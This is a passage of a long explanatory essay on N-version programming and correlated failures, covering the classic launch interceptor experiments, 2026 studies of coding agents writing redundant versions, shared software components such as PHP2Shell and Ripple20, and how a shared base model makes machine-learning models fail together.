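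Walker and Caglayan traced 14 correlated pairs of programs to related misconceptions like this one. They list another 17 pairs in which unrelated errors caused coincident failures, for example because both errors mattered only when the sensors were badly misaligned or the permitted tolerance was very small. Conversely, two programs both mishandled a system failure, but the defect affected them on different inputs, so it never made them fail together. Walker and Caglayan concluded that having teams at different universities did little to prevent shared misconceptions.

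In 2002, student teams in Hong Kong wrote 34 programs for the same problem. *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (Cai, Lyu and Vouk, 2005) compared these programs with the NASA ones. The Hong Kong teams used C instead of Pascal and had a corrected specification, but some of them made the same mistakes as the NASA teams. For instance, the software had to cut each sensor reading down to 12 bits, and eleven NASA teams and four Hong Kong teams forgot to do this.

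Acceptance testing caught those defects. In 100,000 further tests, 30 of the 34 finished Hong Kong programs never failed, and there were only 57 coincident failures. Cai and colleagues attribute these results to the stable specification, a cleaner process and better training.

This is probably the best evidence for Avizienis's side. If the failures had been independent, there would have been about 63 coincident failures, slightly more than the 57 observed. But pairs of programs differed widely from what independence predicts. One pair failed together 25 times when eight were expected, and another never failed together when 17 were expected. All 57 coincident failures involved the same program, a poorly designed one whose programmers had hard-coded the answers to particular test cases. So the result depends on a handful of programs, and even among those the close match to independence is partly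 luck.

### What voting still gained

Voting can still help when programs share mistakes. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, a single program failed on average on about 0.0007 of inputs and a trio on about 0.00004, the 19-fold improvement mentioned earlier. Independent failures would have given an improvement of about 650-fold, so an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the trio's failure rate by a factor of about 34.

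Estimates of the average gain from a trio of the NASA programs vary widely. Bishop puts it at only a factor of four, while Cai and colleagues, using a different statistical method, give 80 to 330. For their own programs, they calculate a gain of about 15,000 by simple counting. That figure is too high because they count each coincident failure in only one trio, when the two programs involved belong to 32. Correcting this lowers the gain to about 460, which is still very large.

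Averages are also a poor guide to how well the particular trio somebody installs will work. According to Bishop, 60% to 80% of the possible NASA trios corrected every failure, depending on operating conditions. But about one trio in ten reduced failures by a fifth or less.

Three programs cost more than one, so the money might be better spent on a single very good program. Les Hatton, a software consultant, argued in 1997 for several versions. He accepted that their failures are dependent, but thought that voting among them improved reliability more than the best development methods of the time did. If a state-of-the-art program fails a tenth as often as an ordinary one, and a voting trio of ordinary programs fails a nineteenth as often, the trio is more reliable. Hatton also expected the trio's advantage to grow as reliability targets rose.

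That last step assumes that voting helps more as the individual programs become more reliable. Littlewood and colleagues found roughly this pattern in Knight and Leveson's data and the opposite in NASA's. Even the favourable evidence is weak, because the largest gain, 92-fold, came from the 12 most reliable programs, which had joint failures on only four of the million inputs. A few more joint failures would have changed the figure a lot.

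Failures became more dependent as programs improved, both in the NASA data and in a 1995 simulation by Djambazov and Popov. Littlewood and colleagues concluded that Hatton's claim cannot hold in general. To know whether several versions are worth their cost, a developer would have to measure the dependence and, harder still, predict how it will change as the programs improve.

Lee Pike's blog post *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009) summarises a 2001 article by Lui Sha, who found that, assuming a fixed budget, one well-funded program was almost always a better choice than several separately written ones. Three teams sharing the money can each spend less on their own program.

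Which side is right depends on how much a single program improves with extra effort. If tripling the budget makes it fail a third as often, three versions together are more reliable with any of the gains above, though only slightly with Bishop's factor of four. If it makes the program fail one-fiftieth as often, the three versions are less reliable in Knight and Leveson's experiment but more reliable in the Hong Kong one. Hardly any of the experiments measured this improvement. Knight and Leveson knew of only one university study, Shimeall and Leveson's, that had compared multiversion programming with other ways of spending the money.

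It is also hard to know in advance whether a given program is good. Any of the six launch interceptor programs that never failed would have beaten the average group of three. But a program with the average failure rate has an 87% chance of passing 200 random tests, so the acceptance test could not have picked out those six.

Bishop adds that voting helps most when the programs are already good. Suppose each of three programs has a 50% chance of being free of defects. The chance that a majority of them are defect-free is also 50%, so on this measure the extra programs add nothing. If each program's chance is 90%, the chance of a defect-free majority rises to 97%. The true benefit is larger, because voting can also mask defects that cause failures on different inputs. Even so, the calculation is a reason to doubt the early hope that voting could make up for poor testing.

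### Why compiler bugs seem not to coincide

Developers can also use separate versions to find defects before release, by running them on the same inputs and investigating every disagreement. Researchers found 31 of 33 distinct defects this way in the programs from the Project on Diverse Software.

John Regehr, a computer scientist at the University of Utah, used the same method on C compilers, the programs that translate C code into machine instructions. For almost three years his group generated random C programs, compiled each one with several compilers and compared the results. They reported about 300 bugs but never saw two independently written compilers produce the same wrong result for a test program.

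Regehr found no sign that a subtle error in a published algorithm had ended up in every compiler. He had half expected to find such shared errors, because compiler writers learn from the same textbooks and papers.

The evidence concerns identical wrong results, so it does not rule out two compilers failing on the same program in different ways. Also, if every compiler gave the same wrong answer, the comparison would not reveal the error. Regehr's remedy was to add more compilers, in the hope that at least one would be right.

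His explanation is that most of these bugs were deep inside the optimizer, the part of a compiler that rewrites code to make it run faster. GCC and LLVM, two widely used compilers, each translate a program into their own internal form before optimizing it, so their developers face different technical problems, which have little to do with the details of the C standard. He suggested that more of the difficulty in the launch interceptor problem came directly from the specification, so every programmer faced the same awkward cases. He therefore thought compilers might well share bugs in tricky, rarely used parts of the C standard that his group had not tested, such as the rules for rounding floating-point numbers.

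## Shared mistakes in programs written by AI coding agents

Multiversion programming was expensive because every extra version needed another team. AI coding agents have largely removed that obstacle. A coding agent is a language model combined with software that lets it write files, run programs and correct its own errors. Hickey (2026), in *Jas*, describes one developer using AI to build five versions of a drawing program in about 120 hours of evening work. For generated programs, step 2 of the argument for multiplying depends on whether different models make different mistakes.

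### The launch interceptor experiment with AI agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with agents in place of students. They used 23 models in five agents: Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini, Cursor and OpenCode. Each model wrote the program once each in Pascal, Python and Rust, for a total of 69 attempts.

Every agent received the original specification, 15 worked examples and the comparison function that the students had used. The prompt did not suggest any algorithms. The 200-case acceptance test, the million random inputs and the definition of a failure followed those of the 1986 experiment. The researchers used a new reference program in Python, which they had checked with 82 tests.

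Forty-eight of the 69 attempts passed the 200 test cases. Twelve of the others produced no usable program, five crashed and four gave a wrong answer. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* points out that the agents had no chance to fix these failures.

Twenty-seven of the agents' 48 programs never failed on the million inputs, compared with six of the students' 27 programs. The agents' programs had an average failure rate of about 0.04%, compared with 0.07% for the students' programs. This is weak evidence that agents program better than people, because later experiments with people, such as the Hong Kong one, also had much lower failure rates than the 1986 one.

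The agents' programs did not fail independently. Two or more of them failed together on 429 inputs, while about 115 would be expected if their failures were independent. The difference is 29 standard deviations, far too large to be chance.

### The wrong circle

Most of the programs that failed did so on two of the 15 launch conditions. Both conditions depend on whether three radar points fit inside a circle of a given radius.

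Three points fit if the smallest circle that encloses them is no bigger than the limit. Many of the programs instead calculated the circumcircle, which passes through all three points. If the points form an acute triangle, the two circles are the same. If one angle is obtuse, the smallest enclosing circle has the longest side as its diameter, and the circumcircle is bigger.

For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) lie almost on a straight line. They fit inside a circle of radius 5, but their circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the radius limit is 8, a program that uses the circumcircle will wrongly report that the points do not fit.

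The published results suggest that 18 programs had this defect, since they are exactly consistent with 18 programs (eight in Rust, five in Pascal and five in Python) failing on the same 419 inputs. Sixteen of these failed on no other inputs. No defect in the 1986 experiment was nearly as widespread.

A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests, so the acceptance test was unlikely to catch this defect. Error masking, described earlier, probably explains why such a basic mistake causes so few failures. One of the two conditions is true if at least one suitably spaced set of three points does not fit, so a wrong answer about one set makes no difference when another set really does not fit.

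Changing the programming language did not help because the mistake is in the geometry, which comes before the code, so an agent can faithfully program the wrong circle in any language. Language does affect other kinds of error. In *Unreliable in Practice?*, Nogueira and Vieira (2026) examined 86,726 generated programs that had failed to compile or had crashed, and found that the types of error varied strongly between languages and models. Developers can easily notice those errors, and an acceptance test removes most of them, but no compiler can detect that a program has calculated the wrong circle.

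All 11 Codex programs that passed the acceptance test ran on the million inputs without failing, while every other agent wrote at least one program that failed. If the 18 programs with the circle defect had been spread at random among the 48, the chance of finding none among those 11 would be about one in 400, so the Codex result was probably not luck. In 121 pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs (φ = 1). The two programs came from different agents in 87 of those pairs and were in different languages in 81.

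### How far the specification was to blame

Ron and colleagues trace most of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. The circle conditions may be hard, but they don't seem ambiguous. *Launch Interceptor Program*, a version of the specification for students, includes a test for whether three points "cannot be contained within or on a circle of radius RADIUS1". The test is false if any circle of that radius contains them.

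The conditions about angles are ambiguous. The angle between two lines might be 170° measured clockwise and 190° measured anticlockwise, and the student version of the specification explicitly allows either direction. In exact arithmetic the choice makes no difference, but the comparison function rounds, so the two methods sometimes disagree when an angle is very close to the limit. Programs by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview used one method and the reference program used the other. This difference accounts for ten of the 429 coincident failures, and those ten may not be failures under the student version's wording.

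When a specification leaves something out, most versions may fill the gap in the same wrong way. For example, in the CMYK colour model (cyan, magenta, yellow and black), setting black to 100% turns any colour black. When a user did this in Hickey's drawing program, three of the four desktop versions reset the other settings to zero, so turning black back down did not restore the user's colour. The fourth version kept those settings. A majority vote would have chosen the wrong behaviour, but comparing the versions exposed the gap, and Hickey corrected the specification. Most such gaps showed up as soon as a second version could be compared with the first.

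The agents may also have learned the circle mistake from the same training data. KTH, the Swedish university where Ron and Monperrus work, has set the launch interceptor program as coursework (*Assignment #1*, 2021), and students have posted solutions online, including daDevBoat's *Decide*. If some of those solutions use the wrong circle, several models could have picked it up in training. Ron and colleagues list shared training data as a possible influence but did not test for it.

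Knight and Leveson suggested that people taught in much the same way make the same oversights. In *N-version programming moves the goal posts* (2026), a message to a mailing list on system safety, Martyn Thomas says he thinks this may also be true of language models. He hopes for more research before anyone relies on versions generated by these models in safety applications.

### Where the gain from voting came from

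Ron and colleagues also simulated a majority vote for all 17,296 possible trios of the 48 programs. The average fell from 387 failures per million inputs for a single program to 131 for a trio, and 11,844 trios never failed. The researchers call this the strongest evidence so far that multiversion programming with coding agents is useful.

The number of programs with the circle defect explains this gain. A trio fails on the 419 shared inputs if at least two of its three programs have the defect. All three have it in 816 trios and exactly two have it in 4,590, so 5,406 trios, or 31% of the total, fail on these inputs. Another 46 trios fail on ten inputs because they contain both of the Gemini programs that differ from the reference program on those inputs. The remaining 11,844 trios have no failures, and the average across all trios is 130.99 failures. Both numbers match the published results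 exactly.

The average can then be split into two parts:

| Failures per million inputs | Single program | Trio |
|---|---|---|
| On the 419 inputs affected by the circle defect | 157 | 131 |
| On all other inputs | 230 | 0.03 |
| Total | 387 | 131 |

Voting removed nearly all the other failures but only a sixth of those on the 419 inputs. Most of the other failures came from one program, which failed on 10,469 inputs and produced 56% of all failures in the experiment. Without that program, the average number of failures would be 173 for a single program and 123 for a trio, so voting would reduce failures by a factor of 1.4 instead of three.

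The same program, which failed on 10,469 inputs, makes the failures look less dependent than they were. Its failures would coincide with those of other programs fairly often by chance, so it accounts for most of the 115 coincident failures expected if the programs failed independently. Without it, the expected number falls to about 31, while the observed number stays at 429.

If the programs had failed independently, the average trio would have failed about 0.3 times in a million inputs. It failed more than 400 times as often as that; the corresponding ratio in Knight and Leveson's experiment was 34. Eckhardt and Lee's model explains why voting helped so little. On the 419 inputs, 37.5% of the programs fail, not far below the 50% at which a majority vote stops helping. Using five programs instead of three would lower the share of systems that fail on those inputs only from 31% to 27%.

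The value of a threefold gain depends on the alternatives. If a developer picked one of the 48 programs at random, there was a 56% chance that it never failed, and picking three raised this to 68%. Any one of the Codex programs would have been as good as the best trio, but nobody knew that before the test.

Checking for disagreements would have worked much better than voting. In 4,590 of the 5,406 trios that failed on the shared inputs, one program gave the right answer but was outvoted by the other two. A system that stopped whenever its programs disagreed would have missed the circle defect only in the 816 trios where all three programs had it, or 5% of all trios. This only works for systems that can stop safely.

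Choosing the most popular answer also did badly in an earlier study of program repair. Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen (2025), in *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair*, asked ten models to fix 525 bugs from real Java projects. The best model fixed 112, and the ten fixed 205 between them. The researchers then selected ten candidate fixes for each bug. When they chose the candidates most similar to the rest, the ten included a working fix for at most 25 bugs, a failure they call the "popularity trap". When they used the same similarity measures to choose varied candidates, the ten included a working fix for 157 to 164 bugs. The comparison puts the popular candidates at a disadvantage, because ten near-copies amount to one guess, and the researchers measured similarity between the texts of the programs, not their outputs. But the results suggest that models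 often converge on the same wrong fix.

### Redundancy effectiveness on 224 problems

The launch interceptor experiment used one specification and only one program from each combination of model and language. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* used 224 programming-contest problems, five languages and three styles of prompt. Twelve models each attempted every combination five times, producing about 200,000 programs. The researchers discarded the 41% that failed three basic tests. They ran the rest on ten ordinary tests per problem and an average of about 21 edge cases, such as the largest permitted input.

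Their main measure is redundancy effectiveness, the share of the gain expected under independence that voting actually delivers. They calculate it in four steps:

1. Find the average reliability of the individual programs, where a program counts as reliable only if it passes every test for its problem.
2. Use each program's failure rate to calculate how often a majority would pass every test if failures were independent and fell on all tests equally often. The difference between this and step 1 is the available gain.
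3. Find how often the majority really does pass every test. The difference between this and step 1 is the actual gain.
4. Add up the actual gains over many groups of programs, and divide by the sum of the available gains.

Suppose three programs each fail three of 30 tests, so none passes all 30 alone. If their failures were independent, a majority vote would pass all 30 tests 43% of the time, so the available gain is 0.43. If all three programs fail the same three tests, the actual gain is zero. If no two programs fail the same test, the majority is always right and the actual gain is 1, which is more than the available gain. Because a single group can produce such extreme values, step 4 adds up many groups before dividing.

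Groups of three programs had a redundancy effectiveness of 0.43, meaning that voting delivered less than half the benefit it would have if the programs had failed independently. Groups of five scored about the same, at 0.44. Average reliability rose only from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five.

The choice of models mattered most. Trios of programs from the same model had an effectiveness of 0.27, compared with 0.44 for trios from different models. Mixing languages raised effectiveness from 0.37 to 0.44, and the style of prompt made hardly any difference. Higher effectiveness does not necessarily mean a more reliable system. Trios from a single model were right slightly more often than mixed ones (0.92 against 0.90), because more of the strong models' programs passed the basic tests, so those models supplied more of the single-model trios.

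No combination beat the best single model. The most reliable pair, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, reached 0.97, while GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98.

Failures coincided more on edge cases than on ordinary tests. For programs that failed at least one test, the study measures how many standard deviations the number of shared failures is above what independence predicts. The average was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases. But this score also grows with the number of tests, T, since it equals the correlation coefficient φ multiplied by √(T − 1). Converting the averages gives a φ of roughly 0.7 for ordinary tests and just under 0.8 for edge cases, which is a much smaller increase.

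The researchers also read about 650 of the faulty programs. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying flaw. The task was to find which values on a grid were connected, and these programs relied on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, instead of examining the layout. Variants of the same flaw therefore caused failures on different inputs, whereas in the 1986 experiment different defects often caused failures on the same inputs. A low failure correlation is thus not good evidence that programs contain different mistakes, even if the correlation is what matters for voting.

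Other flaws appeared mostly in programs written by particular models. On one problem, 254 programs ran out of time because they counted step by step instead of using a direct formula. Four models wrote 209 of these programs, and the strongest models wrote none.

The results may not hold for better models, because the twelve tested were mostly small or inexpensive. The researchers also deliberately left out problems that most programs got right or most got wrong. GPT-5-mini helped to generate the test inputs, which is another weakness. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that programs written by models easily pass tests written by models, which suggests that the tests miss the same errors the programs make. The 2026 researchers checked their tests against human-written solutions and improved any weak ones, but the tests could still have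 missed some shared failures.

### Generated programs and human-written ones

Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, compared programs written by people with programs written by 14 models for the same three problems. The human sample was thousands of programs submitted to a contest website before AI assistance was common. They counted a pair of programs as failing only if both failed on the same test.

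The 3n+1 problem shows how human programmers can share a mistake. The program receives two whole numbers and must examine every number between them. The human-written programs failed about 43% of the time on 3,725 of the 5,000 tests. The tests paired a first number from 1 to 100 with a second from 1 to 50, and the first is larger in exactly 3,725 of these pairs. Many programmers had evidently assumed that the smaller number would come first.

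Programs from commercial models failed those tests only about 2.5% of the time. Programs from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, failed them more than 20% of the time, so they probably often made the same mistake as people.

On this problem, pairs of generated programs were more reliable than pairs of human-written ones. Almeida and colleagues removed the worst programs from each group until a single program failed on average once in 10,000 tests. Human-written pairs then failed 168 times less often than single programs, generated pairs about 3,300 times less often, and pairs with one program of each kind about 6,300 times less often. If the programs had failed independently, pairs would have failed 10,000 times less often, and for some groups of programs the mixed pairs exceeded that factor.

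Results on the other two problems were less impressive. For Factovisors, in which a program must determine whether one number divides the factorial of another, the researchers compared groups with an average failure rate of one in 100,000. The improvement was 212-fold for human pairs, 119-fold for generated pairs and 407-fold for mixed pairs. Independent failures would have given a 100,000-fold improvement. On the third problem, human pairs also beat generated ones at that failure rate. The models' programs had a high failure rate on nearly all the tests for this problem, possibly because they did not print their answers in exactly the required format.

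These factors are less impressive than they sound, because most of the programs left in the groups were perfect. A faulty program fails at least one of the 5,000 tests, so an average failure rate of one in 100,000 means that at most one program in 20 is faulty. Suppose that one in 20 is, and that all the faulty programs fail the same single test. Both programs in a pair will then be faulty one time in 400, so pairs will fail 20 times less often than single programs, even though every faulty program has the same defect.

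Before the researchers removed the worst programs, pairs of generated programs failed only about 1.2 to 4.7 times less often than single ones. The reduction depended on the problem and on the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Higher temperatures made generated programs differ more from each other on two of the three problems, but also produced fewer valid programs. Higher temperatures did not improve pairs with one human-written program, which failed between 2.3 and 15 times less often at every temperature.

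The advantage of mixed pairs may also be smaller now, because many programmers use the same models that would write the other version. The human programmers in this study worked without AI.

### Why the studies disagree about language

All three 2026 studies found that generated programs generally fail together more often than independence predicts. Their results differ on whether using different programming languages helps. It did not help with the circle defect and made a small difference on the 224 contest problems, but Almeida and colleagues report a large effect for 3n+1. When single programs failed once in 20,000 tests, pairing a generated C++ program with a generated Java one improved reliability about 44,000-fold, compared with about 4,800-fold for pairs drawn from all languages together.

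The kind of mistake is probably part of the explanation. Using the wrong circle has nothing to do with the programming language, but some of the defects in the contest programs, such as numbers too large for their variables or too little memory, depend partly on how a language stores data.

The results also depend on how they are measured. At a failure rate of one in 20,000, at least three quarters of the programs in Almeida and colleagues' groups were perfect. The 44,000-fold gain therefore depends on whether the few faulty C++ programs failed on the same tests as the few faulty Java ones. The researchers warn that a single remaining type of defect can distort results for very reliable groups. They also dismiss as deceptive a 2.9-million-fold improvement for pairs of human-written programs and programs from open-weight models.

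Applying their measure to the launch interceptor programs gives a much smaller gain. A pair drawn at random from the 48 would fail on average about seven times less often than a single program, compared with a few thousand times if failures were independent. A pair does better than a trio that votes because it needs only one correct program. In practice, this requires either a safe action to take when the programs disagree, such as shutting down, or a way to tell which program is right.

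The evidence is also mixed on whether models share mistakes more than people do. Ma and colleagues found that errors in generated programs cluster tightly and are less varied than those in human-written programs. But on 3n+1, human programmers shared one mistake that commercial models mostly avoided. Almeida and colleagues' three problems are too few to settle the question, because the result for each can depend on a single trap in its specification.

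## Common suppliers: shared software components and shared base models

Step 1 of the argument for multiplying is that different people developed the versions separately. The launch interceptor experiments came close to this, because every student and every coding agent wrote a whole program. But Knight and Leveson gave all the students the same comparison function, and a bug in it could have affected all 27 programs. Commercial software usually contains far more supplied code, and two teams that have never met can easily buy or download the same component.

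### Layers that separate teams can share

| Layer | How two versions can come to share it |
|---|---|
| Library | Two device makers buy the same ready-made networking code |
| Compiler | A Rust program and a C program both pass through LLVM on the way to machine instructions |
| Language runtime | Two websites need the same PHP software to run their code |
| Operating system | Controllers from two manufacturers both run VxWorks |
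| Cloud service | Two companies rent computers in the same Amazon data centre |
| Machine learning framework | Two laboratories train different models with PyTorch |
| Base model | Two developers adapt the same pretrained model |
| Teacher model | Two developers train their models on text that a third model wrote |

Teams can vary one layer of their software and leave the layer below it unchanged. Even versions written in different languages, such as Rust and C, may both depend on LLVM. Compiling the C version with GCC would be an easy way to remove that overlap, and Regehr's group never saw two independently written compilers produce the same wrong result.

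A shared part matters even if it rarely fails. Suppose two channels each fail once in 1,000 demands, and a library that both contain causes 1% of those failures. If the other failures are independent, the channels fail together about 11 times in a million demands, ten times because of the library and once by coincidence. Adding a third channel with the same library eliminates nearly all the coincidental failures but none of the ten library failures.

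### The PHP flaws of October 2026

About 70% of websites depend on the software that runs the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026, PHP's developers released fixes for two critical flaws, together known as PHP2Shell. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that the flaws were in memory management and error handling, parts of PHP that nearly every request uses.

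PHP limits how much memory a request can use. If a request reached the limit at the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-finished internal data behind and later treat it as valid, which an attacker could use to run code on the server. The other flaw could cause PHP to keep a reference to memory from an earlier request after a fatal error, and a later request could then use that memory.

On servers that run PHP inside the Apache web server, an attacker could trigger the memory-limit flaw without logging in and before any of the website's own code had run. *5 Things To Know About 'Critical' PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) reports that researchers at the security company Wiz demonstrated attacks on WordPress, Drupal and Joomla, three systems for building websites. According to Wiz, even a page that only displays "Hello World" could be vulnerable.

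WordPress, Drupal and Joomla come from different groups of developers, but all three run on PHP, which contained both flaws. The vulnerable code had been in PHP for more than a decade. Comparing the code of the three programs would show that they differ, but would not reveal either flaw. Running them side by side and looking for disagreements would probably not have helped, since ordinary requests seldom reach the memory limit at the moment needed to trigger the flaws.

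Attackers can also make failures less independent, because they choose the inputs. Ordinary visitors might go years without triggering a shared flaw on two websites at once, but an attacker who knows how to exploit it can attack one site after the other. A low failure correlation in normal use is therefore weak evidence about security.

Websites that shared PHP were not all equally exposed. Many servers run PHP as a separate service called PHP-FPM instead of inside Apache. The PHP Foundation confirmed that attackers could run code on those servers only through particular code in the website's own software. Attackers may therefore need different methods for two sites with the same flawed component, or one of the sites may be safe.

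The repair also took longer because so much software depends on PHP. A PHP developer noticed the first signs of the memory-limit problem in 2024, but nobody knew a practical way to exploit it at the time. The possible fixes risked breaking existing websites or forcing other developers to change many add-ons, and work on the fixes stalled repeatedly. On 11 August 2026, the security firm Calif and OpenAI independently reported the same root cause, and Calif showed that attackers could exploit it.

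On the other hand, one set of fixes could protect everyone who installed it. Nine days after the release, Whittaker (2026) concluded in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* that the world had largely avoided a wave of mass website hacks. If every website had its own memory manager, a flaw in one would affect fewer people, but far fewer experts would check each one.

However, the fixes do not reach everyone. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) cites an analysis that found PHP at 5.1 million internet addresses, at least 758,000 of them running versions the PHP project no longer supports. Some owners may not know they have PHP, and the security company Huntress told organisations to look for copies inside other vendors' products, including Windows applications. In November, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's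 Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) described another PHP flaw that could let attackers run code.

### Ripple20: one library under many names

Website developers know that they use PHP, but in 2020 some device makers learned that their products contained a vulnerable library they had never heard of.

The library came from a company called Treck and handled TCP/IP, the rules computers use to communicate over the internet. JSOF, a security company, found a group of flaws in it and named them Ripple20. CISA's *Ripple20 Vulnerabilities Affecting Treck IP Stacks* (2020), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, warned that an attacker could use some of them to take control of a device remotely. JSOF estimated that the flaws could affect hundreds of millions of devices. Industrial Cyber's *Cybersecurity vulnerabilities identified in Treck TCP/IP software library* lists HP, Intel, Schneider Electric,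 Rockwell Automation, Caterpillar and Baxter among the affected vendors.

TechCentral.ie's *Critical flaws in embedded TCP/IP library impact millions of IoT devices* reports that some vendors did not know they had the library because it was inside a hardware module or other component they had bought. Comparing two such vendors' own code would have missed the library, because neither had written it or bought it directly.

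Comparing supplier names could also have failed. Tenable's *Ripple20* explains that the library had circulated for more than two decades under names such as QuadNet, GHNet V2 and KwikNet. A different company managed a separate branch called Kasago. One product might list Treck and another KwikNet for the same library, which is a problem for anyone who relies on component lists as evidence.

Even someone with all the source code might not have noticed the common origin. Treck sold the library as source code, so customers could edit it extensively. Help Net Security's *Zero-day flaws in widespread TCP/IP library open millions of IoT devices* quotes JSOF's explanation that a customer might also rebrand the library, or be acquired and lose track of where it came from. Over time, the library could become "virtually unrecognizable" and still contain the original flaws.

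Editing can also remove a flaw or make it harder to exploit. Critchley and Latonick (2020) tested the flaws for the security company Finite State and, in *False Alarms and Close Calls*, disputed how severe some of them were. They argued that the usual systems for identifying and scoring vulnerabilities do not work for embedded devices (equipment with a built-in computer). If two devices contain the Treck library, there is good reason to suspect a common weakness, but confirming it requires testing both.

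A shared operating system can also cause common defects in separate products. Tenable compares Ripple20 with URGENT/11, eleven flaws that researchers disclosed in 2019. The URGENT/11 flaws were in VxWorks, an operating system for equipment that must respond within strict time limits.

### Why a shared base model increases joint failures

A base model is a pretrained model that developers fine-tune, or train further, to make other models. Training a base model is expensive, so many developers start from the same few. Google's language model BERT, for example, had 24 million downloads in one month of 2022.

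The effect of sharing a base can be worked out for a single input. Imagine drawing a base model B at random from those that developers might use, and let q_B be the probability that a model built on B fails on this input. Now compare k models built on one shared base with k models that each have their own:

1. Once B is fixed, each model built on it fails with probability q_B. If separate fine-tuning makes their remaining failures independent, all k fail with probability q_B^k.
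2. Averaging over the possible bases, the probability that k models on one shared base all fail is E[q_B^k].
3. A model on a randomly drawn base fails with probability E[q_B]. If the k models have separately drawn bases, they all fail with probability (E[q_B])^k.
4. The curve x^k bends upwards, so the average of the powers is at least as large as the power of the average. This is a case of Jensen's inequality.

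So

E[q_B^k] ≥ (E[q_B])^k

With two or more models, the sides are equal only if every base gives the same failure probability.

For example, suppose that models built on 10% of possible base models fail half the time on this input, and models built on the others never fail on it. A single model fails with probability 0.05, whether or not it shares a base with other models. Three models on one shared base all fail with probability 0.1 × 0.5³ = 0.0125. Three models on separate bases all fail with probability 0.05³ = 0.000125, which is a hundred times lower.

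In this example, a majority vote among the three models on a shared base does not reduce the probability of error. If the base is bad, the majority is wrong half the time, so the overall probability of a wrong majority is 0.05, the same as for one model. With separate bases, it falls to about 0.007.

For two models, the difference between the two sides of the inequality is the variance of q_B. Eckhardt and Lee's result has the same form, but their variance comes from differences between inputs, while this one comes from differences between base models on a single input. In practice both occur. Suppose that 1% of inputs are like the one in the example and that no base causes failures on the rest. Each model then fails on 500 inputs in a million, and a pair fails together this often:

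| Pair of models | Joint failures per million inputs |
|---|---|
| On one shared base | 250 |
| On separate bases | 25 |
| If failures were independent | 0.25 |

Using separate base models makes joint failures ten times rarer. Joint failures are still a hundred times as common as they would be if the models failed independently, because the same 1% of inputs are difficult for both.

The calculation also assumes that separate base models are independent draws. But companies train base models on much of the same web text, so if one base model is bad for an input, another is more likely to be bad for it too. Using several base models helps less the more alike they are.

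The inequality compares bases of the same average quality, so it does not imply that developers should always avoid sharing a base. Suppose one base had only a 0.1% chance of being bad for the input, instead of 10%. Three models built on it would all fail with probability 0.000125, exactly as often as three models on separate ordinary bases, but it is hard to know that a base is that good.

### When training again from the same source helps

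Developers who have to share a base model or dataset can train several models from it, but whether this gives enough variety depends on where the failures come from. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies this question mathematically for models trained on the same data.

Some failures come from random choices during training, such as the starting values of a model's parameters. Training again with new random choices can produce a model that gets the input right. A learning method is "replicable" if, with the random choices held fixed, it usually produces the same model from different samples of data. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for replicable methods, the probability that every model fails on an input shrinks exponentially as the number of models grows.

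Other failures come from the data, and more training runs do not help with those. Suppose qualified applicants from a particular group make up one in 1,000 examples. A random training set of 1,000 examples has a 37% chance of containing none of them, and every model trained on that set may then reject such applicants. Reducing that chance to 1% takes about 4,600 examples. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, collecting more data is unavoidable.

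A shared base model can cause either kind of failure. If all the models built on it lack some piece of knowledge, fine-tuning them with different random choices is unlikely to supply it.

### Whether shared parts make models fail the same people

Hundreds of companies use hiring software from the same vendor, so an applicant whom that software wrongly rejects may get no interviews from any of them. This worry motivated *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022), which tests the "component-sharing hypothesis" that systems with shared components are more likely to all fail the same person.

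Their measure extends Bishop's dependency factor to any number of models. A value of 1 means that joint failures are as common as they would be if the models failed independently.

The researchers first tested shared training data. One dataset held 1,000 German credit records, and another held US census survey answers from 3.6 million people. They trained two or three models at a time, each to predict something different, such as whether a person had a job or health insurance. They trained the models either on data from the same people or each on a different random sample of the same size.

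Models trained on data from the same people generally had more joint failures than models trained on separate samples. Error rates were almost identical, so checking only accuracy would have missed the difference. Comparing racial groups would also have missed most of it. In the census data, the measure of joint failures stayed close to 1 for racial groups even when it was clearly higher for individuals.

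In some cases, however, the models with separate samples had as many joint failures as the others, or more. Inputs on which every model fails are rare, so the counts are unstable. The models also did different jobs, which makes them an imperfect stand-in for several versions of one system.

The results for shared base models fitted the hypothesis less well. The researchers trained models to detect earrings or necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Some models started from CLIP, a base model trained on a much larger collection of images and text, and others started from scratch. The models trained from scratch had the most joint failures, although the hypothesis predicted they would have the fewest.

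Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the models trained from scratch had learned peculiarities of the celebrity photographs, because they were trained on nothing else. CLIP's broader training may have protected the models built on it. If so, sharing a base model can reduce joint failures by making the models less dependent on a narrow dataset they also share.

This does not contradict the inequality, which compares one shared base with several separate ones. The experiment compared one shared base with no base, and every model learned from the same photographs. A direct test would also have needed pairs of models built on different bases.

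How developers adapted the base also mattered. Training only a small final layer on top of CLIP, which left the base unchanged, led to more joint failures than fine-tuning all of CLIP, as the hypothesis predicted. The same was true of RoBERTa, a base model for text. But a third method, which changed only 0.08% of RoBERTa's parameters, gave about the same result as changing all of them. The share of parameters that two models have in common is therefore a poor guide to how similarly they fail. For text, the researchers could compare only groups, not individuals, because each model worked on a different collection of documents.

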